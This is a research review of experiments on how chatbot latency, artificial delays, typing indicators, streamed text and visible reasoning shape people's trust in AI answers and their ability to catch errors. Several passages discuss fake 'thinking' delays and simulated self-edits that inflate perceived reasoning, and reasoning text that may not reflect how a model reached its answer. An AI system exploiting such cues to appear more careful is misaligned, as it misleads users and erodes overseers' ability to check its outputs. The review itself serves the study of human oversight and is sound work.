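Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from comparing different ratings. "Thoughtful" is close in meaning to "took some effort", and Efendić and colleagues also found that people credit a slow algorithm with more effort. On ratings closer to belief, Tan and colleagues found no significant change in trust, and Efendić and colleagues found that perceived accuracy fell. So a person can think that a machine worked harder on an answer without believing the answer more. The higher usefulness rating at 9 seconds fits this explanation less well, but it is the weaker of Tan and colleagues' two results.

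Expected difficulty could explain some of the rest. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two studies of 100 people each by changing how much information a forecaster had. The forecast was meant to be easy with nine or ten facts about a student or employee, and hard with one or two. Participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones when the forecast was hard. When it was easy, they rated slow forecasts as less accurate in one study and about as accurate in the other. However, these results pool human and algorithmic forecasters. For algorithms alone, averaged over easy and hard forecasts, speed made no significant difference in either study. Latency had a similar effect on creation and advice tasks in Tan's experiment, but this is a poor test of the idea because neither type of task was obviously easy for a machine.

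Lavnikevich's (2026) master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, offers a better test because half of the answers it used were wrong. Participants saw or heard prewritten AI answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and said whether they believed each one. In a text chat with 36 people, participants on average believed answers to simple questions more often after the short wait and answers to complex questions more often after the long wait, as predicted. In a voice version with 34 people, participants tended to believe quick answers more often overall. The predicted interaction between wait and complexity was not statistically significant in either version, but samples this small could easily miss effects of the size found in other studies.

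Participants in the thesis experiment knew that half the answers were wrong, yet they believed 64.7% of all answers in the text version and 68.2% in the voice version. Even if they accepted every correct answer, they must also have accepted at least 29% of the wrong ones in text and 36% in voice. The effect of a few seconds of latency seems small compared with this overreliance.

Another difference is that Tan's participants sat through their waits, while Efendić's only read about them. Participants can't miss a delay that is described to them, whereas nearly a fifth of Tan's 20-second group reported no delay at all. Reading about a wait also takes up none of their time. This would explain why the effects vary in size but not why they vary in direction, since people in the virtual-reality experiment really waited and still preferred fast replies. Field data suggest little effect in either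 direction. Chen and colleagues studied a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, and found that streamed answers slowed by congestion had no detectable advantage. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Those delays affected the whole answer, not just the first word, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Tan's result.

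Ratings also depend on whether people can compare speeds. Most of Efendić's participants saw fast and slow forecasts from the same algorithm, while each of Tan's participants knew only one speed. But slow forecasts also scored lower in the football study in which each person saw only one speed. The gap there grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the twelfth as people got used to the algorithm. In their other studies, Efendić and colleagues found no effect of the algorithm's speed when they looked only at the first forecast each person saw. People probably infer little from a single slow answer by an unfamiliar system, because they have nothing to compare it with. But an overseer who uses the same tool all day will notice when an answer takes ten times as long as usual.

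Expectations may also have changed since these experiments began. Efendić's and Gnewuch's studies predate ChatGPT, when experienced users knew chatbots as instant and fairly simple. Tan's participants used AI assistants regularly and may have known the slow "reasoning" modes. If experience taught the Karlsruhe students to expect instant replies, it could since have taught people to associate waiting with quality. This is plausible but untested, because Tan and colleagues did not ask participants what they knew about reasoning models. People still rated the virtual characters of 2025 lower when they were slow, although they may expect a talking waiter to reply as quickly as a person would, usually in under a second. Tan and colleagues expect the association between waiting and quality to weaken again if models become faster and users learn that a quick answer can be a good one.

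The difference in what people rated is the best supported of these explanations, because both teams' data show it. Expected difficulty is the best candidate for explaining the rest, but it needs to be tested in a larger version of Lavnikevich's experiment.

### Slowing answers down on purpose

Tan and colleagues call latency a "tunable design variable". They suggest that writing assistants and research tools might deliberately delay replies, and that a system could adjust its pace to the kind of task it detects. For learning software, they propose filling a pause with a question, such as what the user expects the answer to include. Companies have used artificial delays for some time. Gnewuch and colleagues mention that Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about its instant replies.

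One objection to slowing answers down is that it misleads people about their quality. A commentary on longform.social complains that Tan's participants "believed something that wasn't true" and that the researchers then advised developers to make use of that belief. Tan and colleagues also discuss the problem, citing other researchers' term "performative deliberation" for pacing that imitates mental effort and leads users to overestimate how much reasoning took place. They worry that novices would be more easily deceived than experts. Felicia Tan, the lead author, told Washington Square News that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

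One defence of artificial delays is that designers sometimes use harmless illusions to help people, and a pause might encourage reflection. Tan and colleagues think this defence depends on the context and on whether a truthful alternative exists, and they recommend telling users about deliberate pacing or letting them control it. But disclosure would probably undo part of the effect. If answers seem more thoughtful because people think the model is deliberating, telling them the delay is artificial removes their reason to think so. The only remaining benefit would be the time to reflect, and a designer unwilling to disclose the delay is presumably relying on the illusion.

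Adding delays to make answers seem more careful also removes a cue that overseers could use. When a model computes for longer on harder problems, a long wait is a sign that the question was difficult and the answer may need checking. Overseers can no longer rely on that sign once a designer adds artificial delays.

There is no direct evidence yet that artificial delays make people accept more wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found no significant change in trust, and Lavnikevich's samples were too small to settle the question. The case against adding delays therefore rests more on honesty than on proven harm to oversight. The case for adding them is no stronger, because few people seem to use an empty wait to think. Of the 140 participants who commented on the delay in Tan's experiment, only five, all in the 9-second groups, described using the time, for example to reread the instructions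 or plan their next question.

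## Experiments on whether delays and pauses change decisions

Tan's participants asked a chatbot for slogans, so they had little to work out while they waited. People who have to estimate or diagnose something can start working on the answer before the advice arrives. Estimation and diagnosis tasks also have right answers, so researchers can measure whether a change in timing leads people to accept more wrong advice.

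### Slow algorithms, good and bad

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of online and in-person experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm was either good or bad, and it responded faster or slower. With slower responses, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". Both changes are improvements, but the modest drop in following bad algorithms matters more for oversight. Park and colleagues think slowing the algorithm down may be worthwhile for decisions such as parole.

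Interviews with the in-person participants in Park (2020), *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, suggest that the wait helped by giving them time to think about the task, consider how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and compare the two. Participants may have made the wait sound more purposeful in hindsight than it was, but their account fits their decisions. The wait affected their use of good and bad algorithms differently, as we would expect if it gave them time to think. If slowness had only made the algorithm look careful, they would have followed both kinds more, and if it had only made the algorithm look faulty, they would have followed both less.

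The labour illusion could also produce a split, since people may be harsher on a machine that seems to work hard and then gets an obvious answer wrong. The interviews favour the time-to-think explanation but don't prove it. The experiments also compared good algorithms with bad ones, which made the user's task easier than an overseer's usual job. Someone working with a bad algorithm sees many errors and can learn to discount it, whereas an overseer has to spot an occasional error from a system that is usually right.

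Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) also tested slow advice in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion in Fast and Slow Thinking Tasks*, an incentivised laboratory experiment with 116 students. They varied whether the AI responded quickly or slowly and whether the task called for fast, intuitive thinking or slow, deliberate thinking. In both kinds of task, students showed less algorithm aversion (reluctance to take advice from an algorithm) when the AI responded slowly.

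An overall measure of aversion can't show whether the students followed more wrong advice as well as more right advice. The experiment was also small, with about 29 students for each combination of speed and task.

The result contradicts the football study by Efendić and colleagues, in which people preferred an algorithm's fast forecasts. One possible reason is that Efendić's participants did not have to wait. A real wait may have given some students time to become more comfortable with the advice, which could have outweighed a bad impression of a slow machine.

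### A wait before the advice and a pause after it

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested 10-second waits before and after the AI's advice. Each condition had 30 participants with university degrees, who each answered 30 two-option science questions. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People got 67% right on their own, and the simulated AI was right 71% of the time.

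The trust ratings helped to predict what people did on the next question. In a companion study with doctors, participants accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore slowed the interaction down only when trust was very low or very high:

- When trust was below 5, the message "AI is thinking..." appeared for 10 seconds before the advice, although the simulated AI did no extra reasoning.
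- When trust was above 8, the advice appeared with a request to consider it carefully, and participants had to wait 10 seconds before they could enter a final answer.

One group got only the "AI is thinking" message, another got only the forced pause, a third got whichever suited their current trust, and a control group got neither. The message did not reduce underreliance or improve final accuracy. The forced pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. It also lowered the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates, so people did not simply reject good advice as often as bad.

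Srinivasan and Thomason show the sizes of these effects only in a chart. As a baseline, people who did the same task without either wait switched to the AI's wrong answer in 34.8% of cases where they had been right, and rejected its right answer in 40.7% of cases where they had been wrong.

The experiment was small for measuring how much the pause reduces overreliance. If the AI is wrong 29% of the time and people are right 67% of the time, each person should be right when the AI is wrong on about six questions out of 30. Thirty people would produce about 175 such cases, and the pause applied only to those in which trust was above 8. An experiment would need roughly 330 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 35% to 25%, and more if a few people supplied most of the cases. A benefit from the pause is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

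The wait after the advice worked and the wait before it didn't, but timing wasn't the only difference between them. The message went to people with low trust and was meant to make them accept more advice, while the pause went to people with high trust and was meant to make them accept less. The message also made a claim about the machine, while the pause came with an instruction to the user. Any of these differences could explain the results.

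The design also left people little to do during the earlier wait. Before "AI is thinking..." appeared, everyone had already chosen an answer, and the buttons for that first choice had stayed locked for 10 seconds so that people would read the question. In ordinary use, people often ask for advice before they have an answer, and 10 seconds might be enough to form one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, expected a wait before the advice to help because users could form a hypothesis during the wait and then check the AI's explanation against it.

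In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, underreliance fell by 13 to 31% when people with low trust saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. But they also had to wait 15 seconds before entering a final answer, to encourage them to read the explanation. Some of the benefit may have come from this pause, which would mean that a wait after the advice can help people with low trust too. A group with the same wait but no explanation would have tested this.

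A tool that paused only when trust was high would also need to estimate the user's trust, because users outside an experiment rarely rate it after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this using data from earlier questions, such as the AI's recent accuracy, but none of their methods reliably identified when trust was high or low.

### Time pressure

If extra time helps people catch errors, taking time away should make them miss more. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules, so a careful person could work out the best medicine from the information on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%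 of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, half of the participants saw two timers. One counted down the 20-minute session, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out. There was no penalty for running over. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer before seeing it.

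| When the advice appeared | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers raised overreliance from 0.41 to 0.59, a statistically significant increase. When people answered before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. Their measure counts every final answer that matched a wrong or second-best recommendation, so it includes some fairly harmless agreement, as well as mistakes people would have made without the advice.

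Time pressure hardly changed accuracy among people who had AI advice. When the advice was shown alongside the puzzle, accuracy fell by only 0.03, while overreliance rose by 0.18. Among people without AI, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI alone averaged 0.70, so relying on it was a good way for people in a hurry to maintain their accuracy. Measuring only speed and accuracy would miss the decline in checking.

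In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, not a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked under time pressure kept up the fast pace after the timers disappeared, which likely explains the result. If overseers do the same, they may not go back to checking carefully in a quiet hour after a busy one.

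The effect of hurry also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for that first decision did not consistently change their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time after the advice usually reduced it, presumably because they had less time to change their minds. Rastogi and colleagues found that more time made people less likely to stay close to the AI's suggestion. Hurry may therefore favour whichever answer came first, the AI's or the person's own. The slight rise in overreliance among Swaroop's participants who answered first doesn't quite fit this explanation, but their timers covered both stages.

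If having little time after the advice makes people keep their own answers, a forced pause could make them switch more often, to wrong advice as well as right. The pause in *Adjust for Trust* instead made people switch to wrong advice less often, perhaps because it applied only to people who were already very willing to switch.

Experts under time pressure are similarly swayed by AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing.

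In about 7% of the assessments made with AI, an expert whose own estimate had been on the right side of that line moved to the wrong side by following a wrong AI estimate. The rate was no higher under time pressure, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under pressure, though still slightly less than their own earlier estimate.

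The unchanged rate is weak evidence that time pressure is harmless. If all 28 experts assessed all 20 images, 7% is about 39 cases, roughly 20 with the time limit and 20 without. That is too few to detect anything but a large difference. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and this kind of mistake was impossible. The change in weight is more informative because every image contributes to it. However, the experts always did the task without AI first, so practice may explain some of the general improvement that Rosbach and colleagues saw with AI.

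A queue of waiting people can create pressure without a timer. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants serve simulated customers with help from a better or a worse algorithm. The study had about 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. But only those with both fast arrivals and the better algorithm worked faster than people without an algorithm, and they increasingly defaulted to the advice as the session went on. With a good algorithm, this improved the service. An overseer with a long queue and a system that is usually right is in the same position, and would have little reason to notice the habit forming until the system made a serious mistake.

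### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

People may also take longer because they think a decision is important. In Johnson's experiment with an invented bone disease, the group that had more money at risk and was told the illness was life-threatening took longer over diagnoses made with AI (a standardised difference of 0.44). The extra time did not help them reject wrong advice. When their own diagnosis had been right and the AI's was wrong, the median participant in this group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054).

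Johnson also examined whether people who took longer over a particular image made better use of the advice. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. One standard deviation of extra time was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09), but also with lower odds of switching to right advice (0.58).

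In the high-stakes group, the link between extra time and keeping a right answer disappeared. The statistical model multiplies the odds ratio of 3.09 by 0.32 for this group, which gives about 1, or no relationship. The estimates suggest that extra time neither helped nor harmed this group, although Johnson describes longer deliberation under high stakes as increasingly associated with following wrong advice.

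Johnson didn't control how long people took, so these results don't show what extra time does by itself. People probably spend longer on images that confuse them, and confusion is a good reason to consider the AI's opinion. Worry about making a serious mistake could also lead people to take longer and give the AI's opinion more weight, if following it feels like sharing the responsibility.

Monetary stakes had a better effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In two of its experiments, they raised the share of correct answers when people had AI advice, and in one of these, people also asked for the advice much less often. Participants could decline to answer, and they did so more often when money was at stake. Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis every time, so a worried person who doubted both their own answer and the AI's still had to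 pick one. Letting people say "I don't know" may help higher stakes lead to caution instead of deference, but no experiment has directly compared allowing people to decline with requiring an answer.

### Separating a signal from time to check

Some of the experiments come close to separating a delay's effect as a signal of the machine's effort from its effect as time to think. Efendić's experiments tested the signal almost alone, because they displayed response times without making anyone wait, and slow times lowered reliance on the algorithms. The "AI is thinking" message was also mostly a signal, since people had already made up their minds, and it had no clear effect. The forced pause gave people time without suggesting that the machine was still working, although the request to consider the advice carefully may have contributed to its benefit. Time pressure also doesn't change how hard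 the machine seems to be working, but a red timer adds stress as well as reducing the time available.

Park's experiments are the best evidence that an ordinary wait before the advice can do more than act as a signal, because the wait had opposite effects for good and bad algorithms. Lebedeva's can't show whether a wait does more than that unless the results are broken down by whether the advice was right.

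Outside the laboratory, people can respond to a wait by leaving. On the French chatbot site that Chen and colleagues studied, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Follow-up questions are one way to check an answer, so a delay meant to encourage reflection could instead reduce checking.

An experiment could separate signal, time and position by assigning people at random to four groups, all with the same advice:

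| Group | Sign that the machine is working harder | Time to think | Advice visible during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | No | No | No wait |
| 10 seconds before the advice, with "AI is thinking" | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 seconds before the advice, with a notice that requests are in a queue | No | Yes | No |
| 10 seconds after the advice, with the answer buttons locked | No | Yes | Yes |

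The two groups that wait for the advice wait equally long, so a difference between them would come from the signal. Comparing the queue group with the group that gets advice at once would show the effect of time. Comparing the queue group with the locked-button group would show whether people use that time better with the advice in front of them. The researchers could hold requests in a real queue so that the notice is true.

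Participants should not have to record a first answer, because that would give everyone time to think before the wait began. A separate group could answer the same questions without AI, to show how often people are right on their own. The AI should be right most of the time, as in real use, with enough planted errors to measure overreliance. Every group should include people with high and low trust, so that when the wait occurs no longer depends on how trusting a participant is.

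## Experiments on typing indicators, streamed text and visible reasoning

While people wait for a reply, chatbots usually show moving dots, a message about the delay, the answer word by word, or a running account of the model's reasoning. Of these, only the reasoning could help a user spot a mistake. Most experiments on dots, messages and streaming measure satisfaction, social presence or preference, while those on visible reasoning come closer to measuring whether people catch errors.

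### Typing indicators and explained delays

*The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) tested two designs of typing indicator in an online experiment. Its preliminary results suggest that graphical indicators raise social presence, but only among people new to chatbots. A short pause had a similar effect in the same team's later experiment. Most users of AI assistants are no longer new to them, so graphical indicators may do little to make a chatbot seem human.

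Dots can still make a long wait easier to accept. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, had 214 students watch a recorded chat in which a customer booked a hotel room. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without showing animated dots first. Without the dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 after 5 seconds and 4.40 after 20 seconds. With the dots, satisfaction after 20 seconds was 5.45, so the dots prevented most of the drop, but they made no significant difference at the shorter waits.

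Kim and colleagues attribute this to social presence, but the statistical support is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for that part of the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.95, only just excluding zero. A simpler explanation is that 20 seconds of nothing looks like a fault, and dots show that the system is still running. A progress bar would do the same without suggesting that a person is typing, but the experiment didn't include one. Their second experiment varied how sympathetically the chatbot handled a complaint. People were more willing to use a sympathetic chatbot that paused for 5 seconds than one that replied instantly (5.80 compared with 4.44). The researchers think instant sympathy seems insincere.

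Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) measured trust in *Explaining the Wait*. They showed recorded chats about astronomy to people recruited online and analysed the answers of 194. The chatbot replied either almost instantly or after a delay that grew with the length and complexity of the reply, about four seconds in one example. Half of the participants also saw a message explaining the speed. They read that the instant chatbot was searching for the best match "in my knowledge base", or that the slower one was generating the answer "from my latest AI model".

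The message raised average trust in the instant chatbot from 5.58 to 6.04 out of 7. For the slower chatbot, trust was 5.91 without a message and 5.81 with one, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people already expect a generated answer to take time, so only an instant reply needs explaining. But one message mentioned a "knowledge base" and the other an "AI model". A knowledge base may simply sound more reliable, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of explaining the speed. Without messages, people trusted the slower chatbot more, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction.

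The extra trust had nothing to do with accuracy. The researchers had prepared every reply in advance with ChatGPT, so neither message was true, and they chose astronomy partly because participants would find the answers hard to judge. One untrue sentence raised trust by nearly half a point, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also make people accept more wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason tested decisions more directly by showing an "AI is thinking" message to people with low trust, and it did not reduce underreliance.

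Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, made a chatbot type like a person. One version typed steadily, another hesitated between words, and a third both hesitated and edited what it had written. Participants chatted with all three about their hobbies without knowing whether each partner was a person or a machine. On a five-point scale, the version that hesitated and edited scored 2.91 for human-likeness, the steady one 2.46 and the one that only hesitated 1.73. Six participants liked the editing version best, three the steady one and two the one that only hesitated.

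Those preferences come from only 11 people, because nine of the 20 recruits did not provide usable data, and the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. According to the abstract, editing improved perceived trustworthiness, but the questionnaire had no item on trust. The design matters for oversight mainly because the edits were fake. People reasonably treat self-correction as a sign that someone has checked the work, but the software only swapped randomly chosen words for synonyms, or typed redundant words and deleted them. Participants nevertheless described the editing version as "smarter", and some interpreted its slowness as thinking.

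Of these experiments on indicators, messages and typing style, only Zhang and colleagues' measured trust on a scale. None measured whether people caught errors.

### Streamed text

The strongest evidence that streaming changes opinions comes from compar:IA, the French chatbot-voting site where Chen and colleagues also studied slow answers. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor's opening prompt was one that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to request a fresh answer, which streamed onto the screen, or replay a stored one. The developers wanted replays to look like streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

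Chen and colleagues found that replayed answers won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replayed and a fresh answer. Among the 265 stored texts that received such votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors could also add labels to a vote. With the text held constant, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call an answer complete when it appeared at once, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

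Display speed doesn't change a text's accuracy, so either streaming led visitors to overlook real errors, which would harm oversight, or instant display led them to suspect errors that weren't there, in which case streaming would spare people false alarms. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone which happened. Visitors also chose the labels together with the vote, so a label may only justify a preference they already had. Because the site publishes its data, researchers could grade the stored texts for accuracy and see whether the extra "incorrect" labels fell mostly on texts that were wrong.

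Part of the penalty comes from contrast with the answer next to it. When both answers streamed, 5.6% of answers received a thumbs-up. A replay's chance of a thumbs-up was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer streamed, but only 1.4 points lower when the other answer was also a replay. The penalty may therefore be smaller for a recommendation that appears complete on a clerk's form, with no streaming text next to it. The prompts were also unusual, in that the ten most common ones, many of them short questions such as what the capital of France is, account for 62% of the answers that the software could have replayed.

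Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, compared streaming speeds. They asked 297 people to imagine writing stories or tourism material with an AI tool that continued their text. The continuation appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute but backwards or in random order. They paired texts and display styles at random, so differences in the writing should not have favoured any style.

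People rated the text's quality highest at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read. Display style had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in quality ratings once genre is set aside, compared with 19% for reading comfort. The tool seemed more human-like at 160 and 600 words per minute than at 6,000, and less trustworthy when the text appeared backwards or in random order. One participant liked the slow version because it "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", which led them to assume the response was accurate. But the passages were mostly fiction and promotional writing, and the researchers planted no errors in them.

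Streaming speed could affect how many errors readers catch by changing how well they understand the text. Zhou and colleagues describe an older experiment by Tombaugh and colleagues on computer displays, in which people understood text better at about 300 words per minute than at about 150 or 9,600, and as well at about 1,200 as at 300. Chatbots can stream text faster than anyone reads, and someone who tries to keep up may take in less of it. But readers can go back over the finished answer, which should limit the harm.

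Streaming may also make people more willing to accept an answer. According to Chen and colleagues, Jin and Gong found that people accept AI responses more readily when the text appears word by word rather than line by line, because it feels more immersive. The effect was weaker when people needed to understand the content, as an overseer does.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of streaming on error detection. Anderl and colleagues also made answers appear as if someone were typing them, and included inaccurate text, but they compared a chat with an encyclopedia-style article, so the typing was only one of several differences. A direct test would give two groups identical answers with planted errors, stream the answers to one group and show them all at once to the other, then count the errors each group catches.

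### Visible reasoning

Visible reasoning gives users something to check, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and an overseer may find it convincing even when it does not.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged AI answers they could not verify. Reasoning text and explanations that the model wrote afterwards both made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Showing the reasoning therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Only the format that the paper calls "dual explanation" made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overseers who can look things up might do better, but many would have to interrupt their work to check.

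Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether it matters how an AI's reasoning appears. Sixty-eight people each asked a simulated AI six factual questions, read its answers and reasoning, and decided whether to accept each answer. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, a second saw it after a short delay that depended on its length, and a third had to click a button to see it. The button only showed or hid the text, so it offered much less than the interactive reasoning displays that other researchers have tested as remedies.

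People accepted 89% of answers with instant reasoning, 95% with delayed reasoning and 88% with reasoning on demand. These differences were not statistically significant, but each group had only about 23 people. Given how much acceptance varied within groups, an experiment this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points, and the largest gap was seven. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate effect of timing. It also had no group without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning itself made people more willing to accept answers.

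Stated certainty had a clearer effect. Some explanations ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an admission of doubt, and the rest with neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers with stated certainty, 84% with stated uncertainty and 91% with neither. This comparison is more sensitive than the one between display formats because every participant saw each kind of ending twice, but the gap between certainty and uncertainty was still only about 16 decisions out of 136. Trust in the information followed the same order, at 4.14, 3.75 and 3.97 out of 5.

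Half of the explanations contained deliberately flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues seem to have written two versions of the reasoning for every question, both leading to the same correct answer. In their example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly says no in both versions. In the flawed version, the AI first places Miami in California, then says that it lies on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast.

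If all the answers were correct, accepting them was always the right decision. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, so flawed reasoning led them to reject more correct answers. The sentence admitting doubt did too. That sentence might have helped if some of the answers had been wrong, but this experiment didn't test that. It measures underreliance and how much people react to flawed reasoning, but not overreliance.

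In a larger experiment, researchers asked 800 American crowd workers directly whether they had noticed a flaw in an AI's reasoning. Each worker saw a picture of a social situation, the AI's verdict on whether it was morally wrong, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The verdict either matched or contradicted the consensus of earlier human raters. The table gives the percentage of participants who said the reasoning contained an error.

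| Reasoning | Verdict matched the consensus | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict matched the consensus, people missed about half of the contradictions, about half of the invented details and more than two thirds of the missing steps. When the verdict contradicted the consensus, they reported more of these flaws, but they also reported far more flaws in sound reasoning. In both cases, averaged over the three kinds of flaw, they reported flaws about 42 percentage points more often in flawed reasoning than in sound reasoning. A verdict that people disagreed with therefore seems to have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at telling bad reasoning from good. Overseers would be least suspicious when reading the reasoning to check whether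 a plausible answer rests on a mistake.

The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone while keeping its content and length almost the same. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust differed little, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7.

These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because the figures in the table average about 57.5% for flawed reasoning alone and 47% with sound reasoning included. Some of the drop under confident wording could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably hid some real flaws too.

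Confidence raised trust in Sun's experiment but not in this one. The tasks may explain the difference, since people who don't know a fact have reason to consider how sure the AI sounds, while most people have their own view of whether an action is wrong. Sun and colleagues also expressed the confidence in a separate sentence that was hard to miss, whereas in the moral explanations it was part of the wording.

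People who noticed a flaw trusted the AI much less (1.99 out of 7) than people who missed one (3.12), and those who missed one trusted it almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.23). Noticing a flaw may lower trust, but people who already distrust AI may also look harder for mistakes. The results do suggest that a flaw barely lowers trust when people miss it. In reasoning that six current models produced on their own, the researchers found that the most common flaw was missing steps, which was also the flaw people were least likely to notice.

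## Experiments showing the same text as a chat or as an article

Most chatbot answers come without visible reasoning, so readers can look for errors only in the answer itself. Two teams tested whether the chat format affects how well people spot errors by showing them the same text, errors included, as a chat reply and as an article. Both found that people were worse at telling accurate text from inaccurate text in chat, although the evidence is weaker for typed chat than for voice. The formats also differed in other ways, such as animation, pictures and the apparent author, and any of these could have contributed.

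### Typed chat, voice and encyclopedia entry

Anderl and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in Britain in June and October 2023, with 1,222 people in the final analyses. In June, 556 people got answers to six general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers as Wikipedia entries. Another watched videos of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of an Alexa speaker saying them. The information was the same in all three formats.

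Each answer had an accurate version and a faulty version with two to four errors. Every participant got three accurate and three faulty answers, and the topics that were faulty for half of the participants were accurate for the other half. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that a reader could notice without knowing the subject. For example, the faulty answer about meeting a wolf advised making loud noises so that the wolf would not notice you. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was.

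The table gives the p-values for differences in discernment.

| Comparison | June (556 people) | October (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia | < 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia | 0.212 | 0.029 |
| Voice and typed chat | 0.02 | 0.665 |

Discernment was lower with voice than with the encyclopedia in both experiments. For typed chat, October is the fairer test, because the researchers predicted the effect only after seeing a hint of it in June. A p-value of 0.029 from one planned test is moderate evidence. Both the June and October results are compatible with a single modest effect that a study of this size will sometimes miss.

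In October the researchers used only four of the six topics. One of the two they dropped was about the number of bones in the body. In June, people who got that answer by typed chat or voice had found the accurate version slightly less credible than the faulty one. That result favoured the prediction, so dropping the topic probably made the October results less likely to support it. But the remaining texts were the same as in June, so the conclusion about typed chat depends on the errors in four short answers.

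The loss of discernment was small. Setting other factors aside, the interaction between format and accuracy explained about 3% of the variation in ratings in June and 2% in October. Accuracy explained 22% in June but only 6% in October, so by then people were not very good at spotting the errors in any format. As planned, Anderl and colleagues also excluded the roughly 7% of participants who admitted looking up facts online. The results therefore describe people judging an answer unaided, whereas a careful overseer would look up facts when the answer was important.

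### Brand names and social presence

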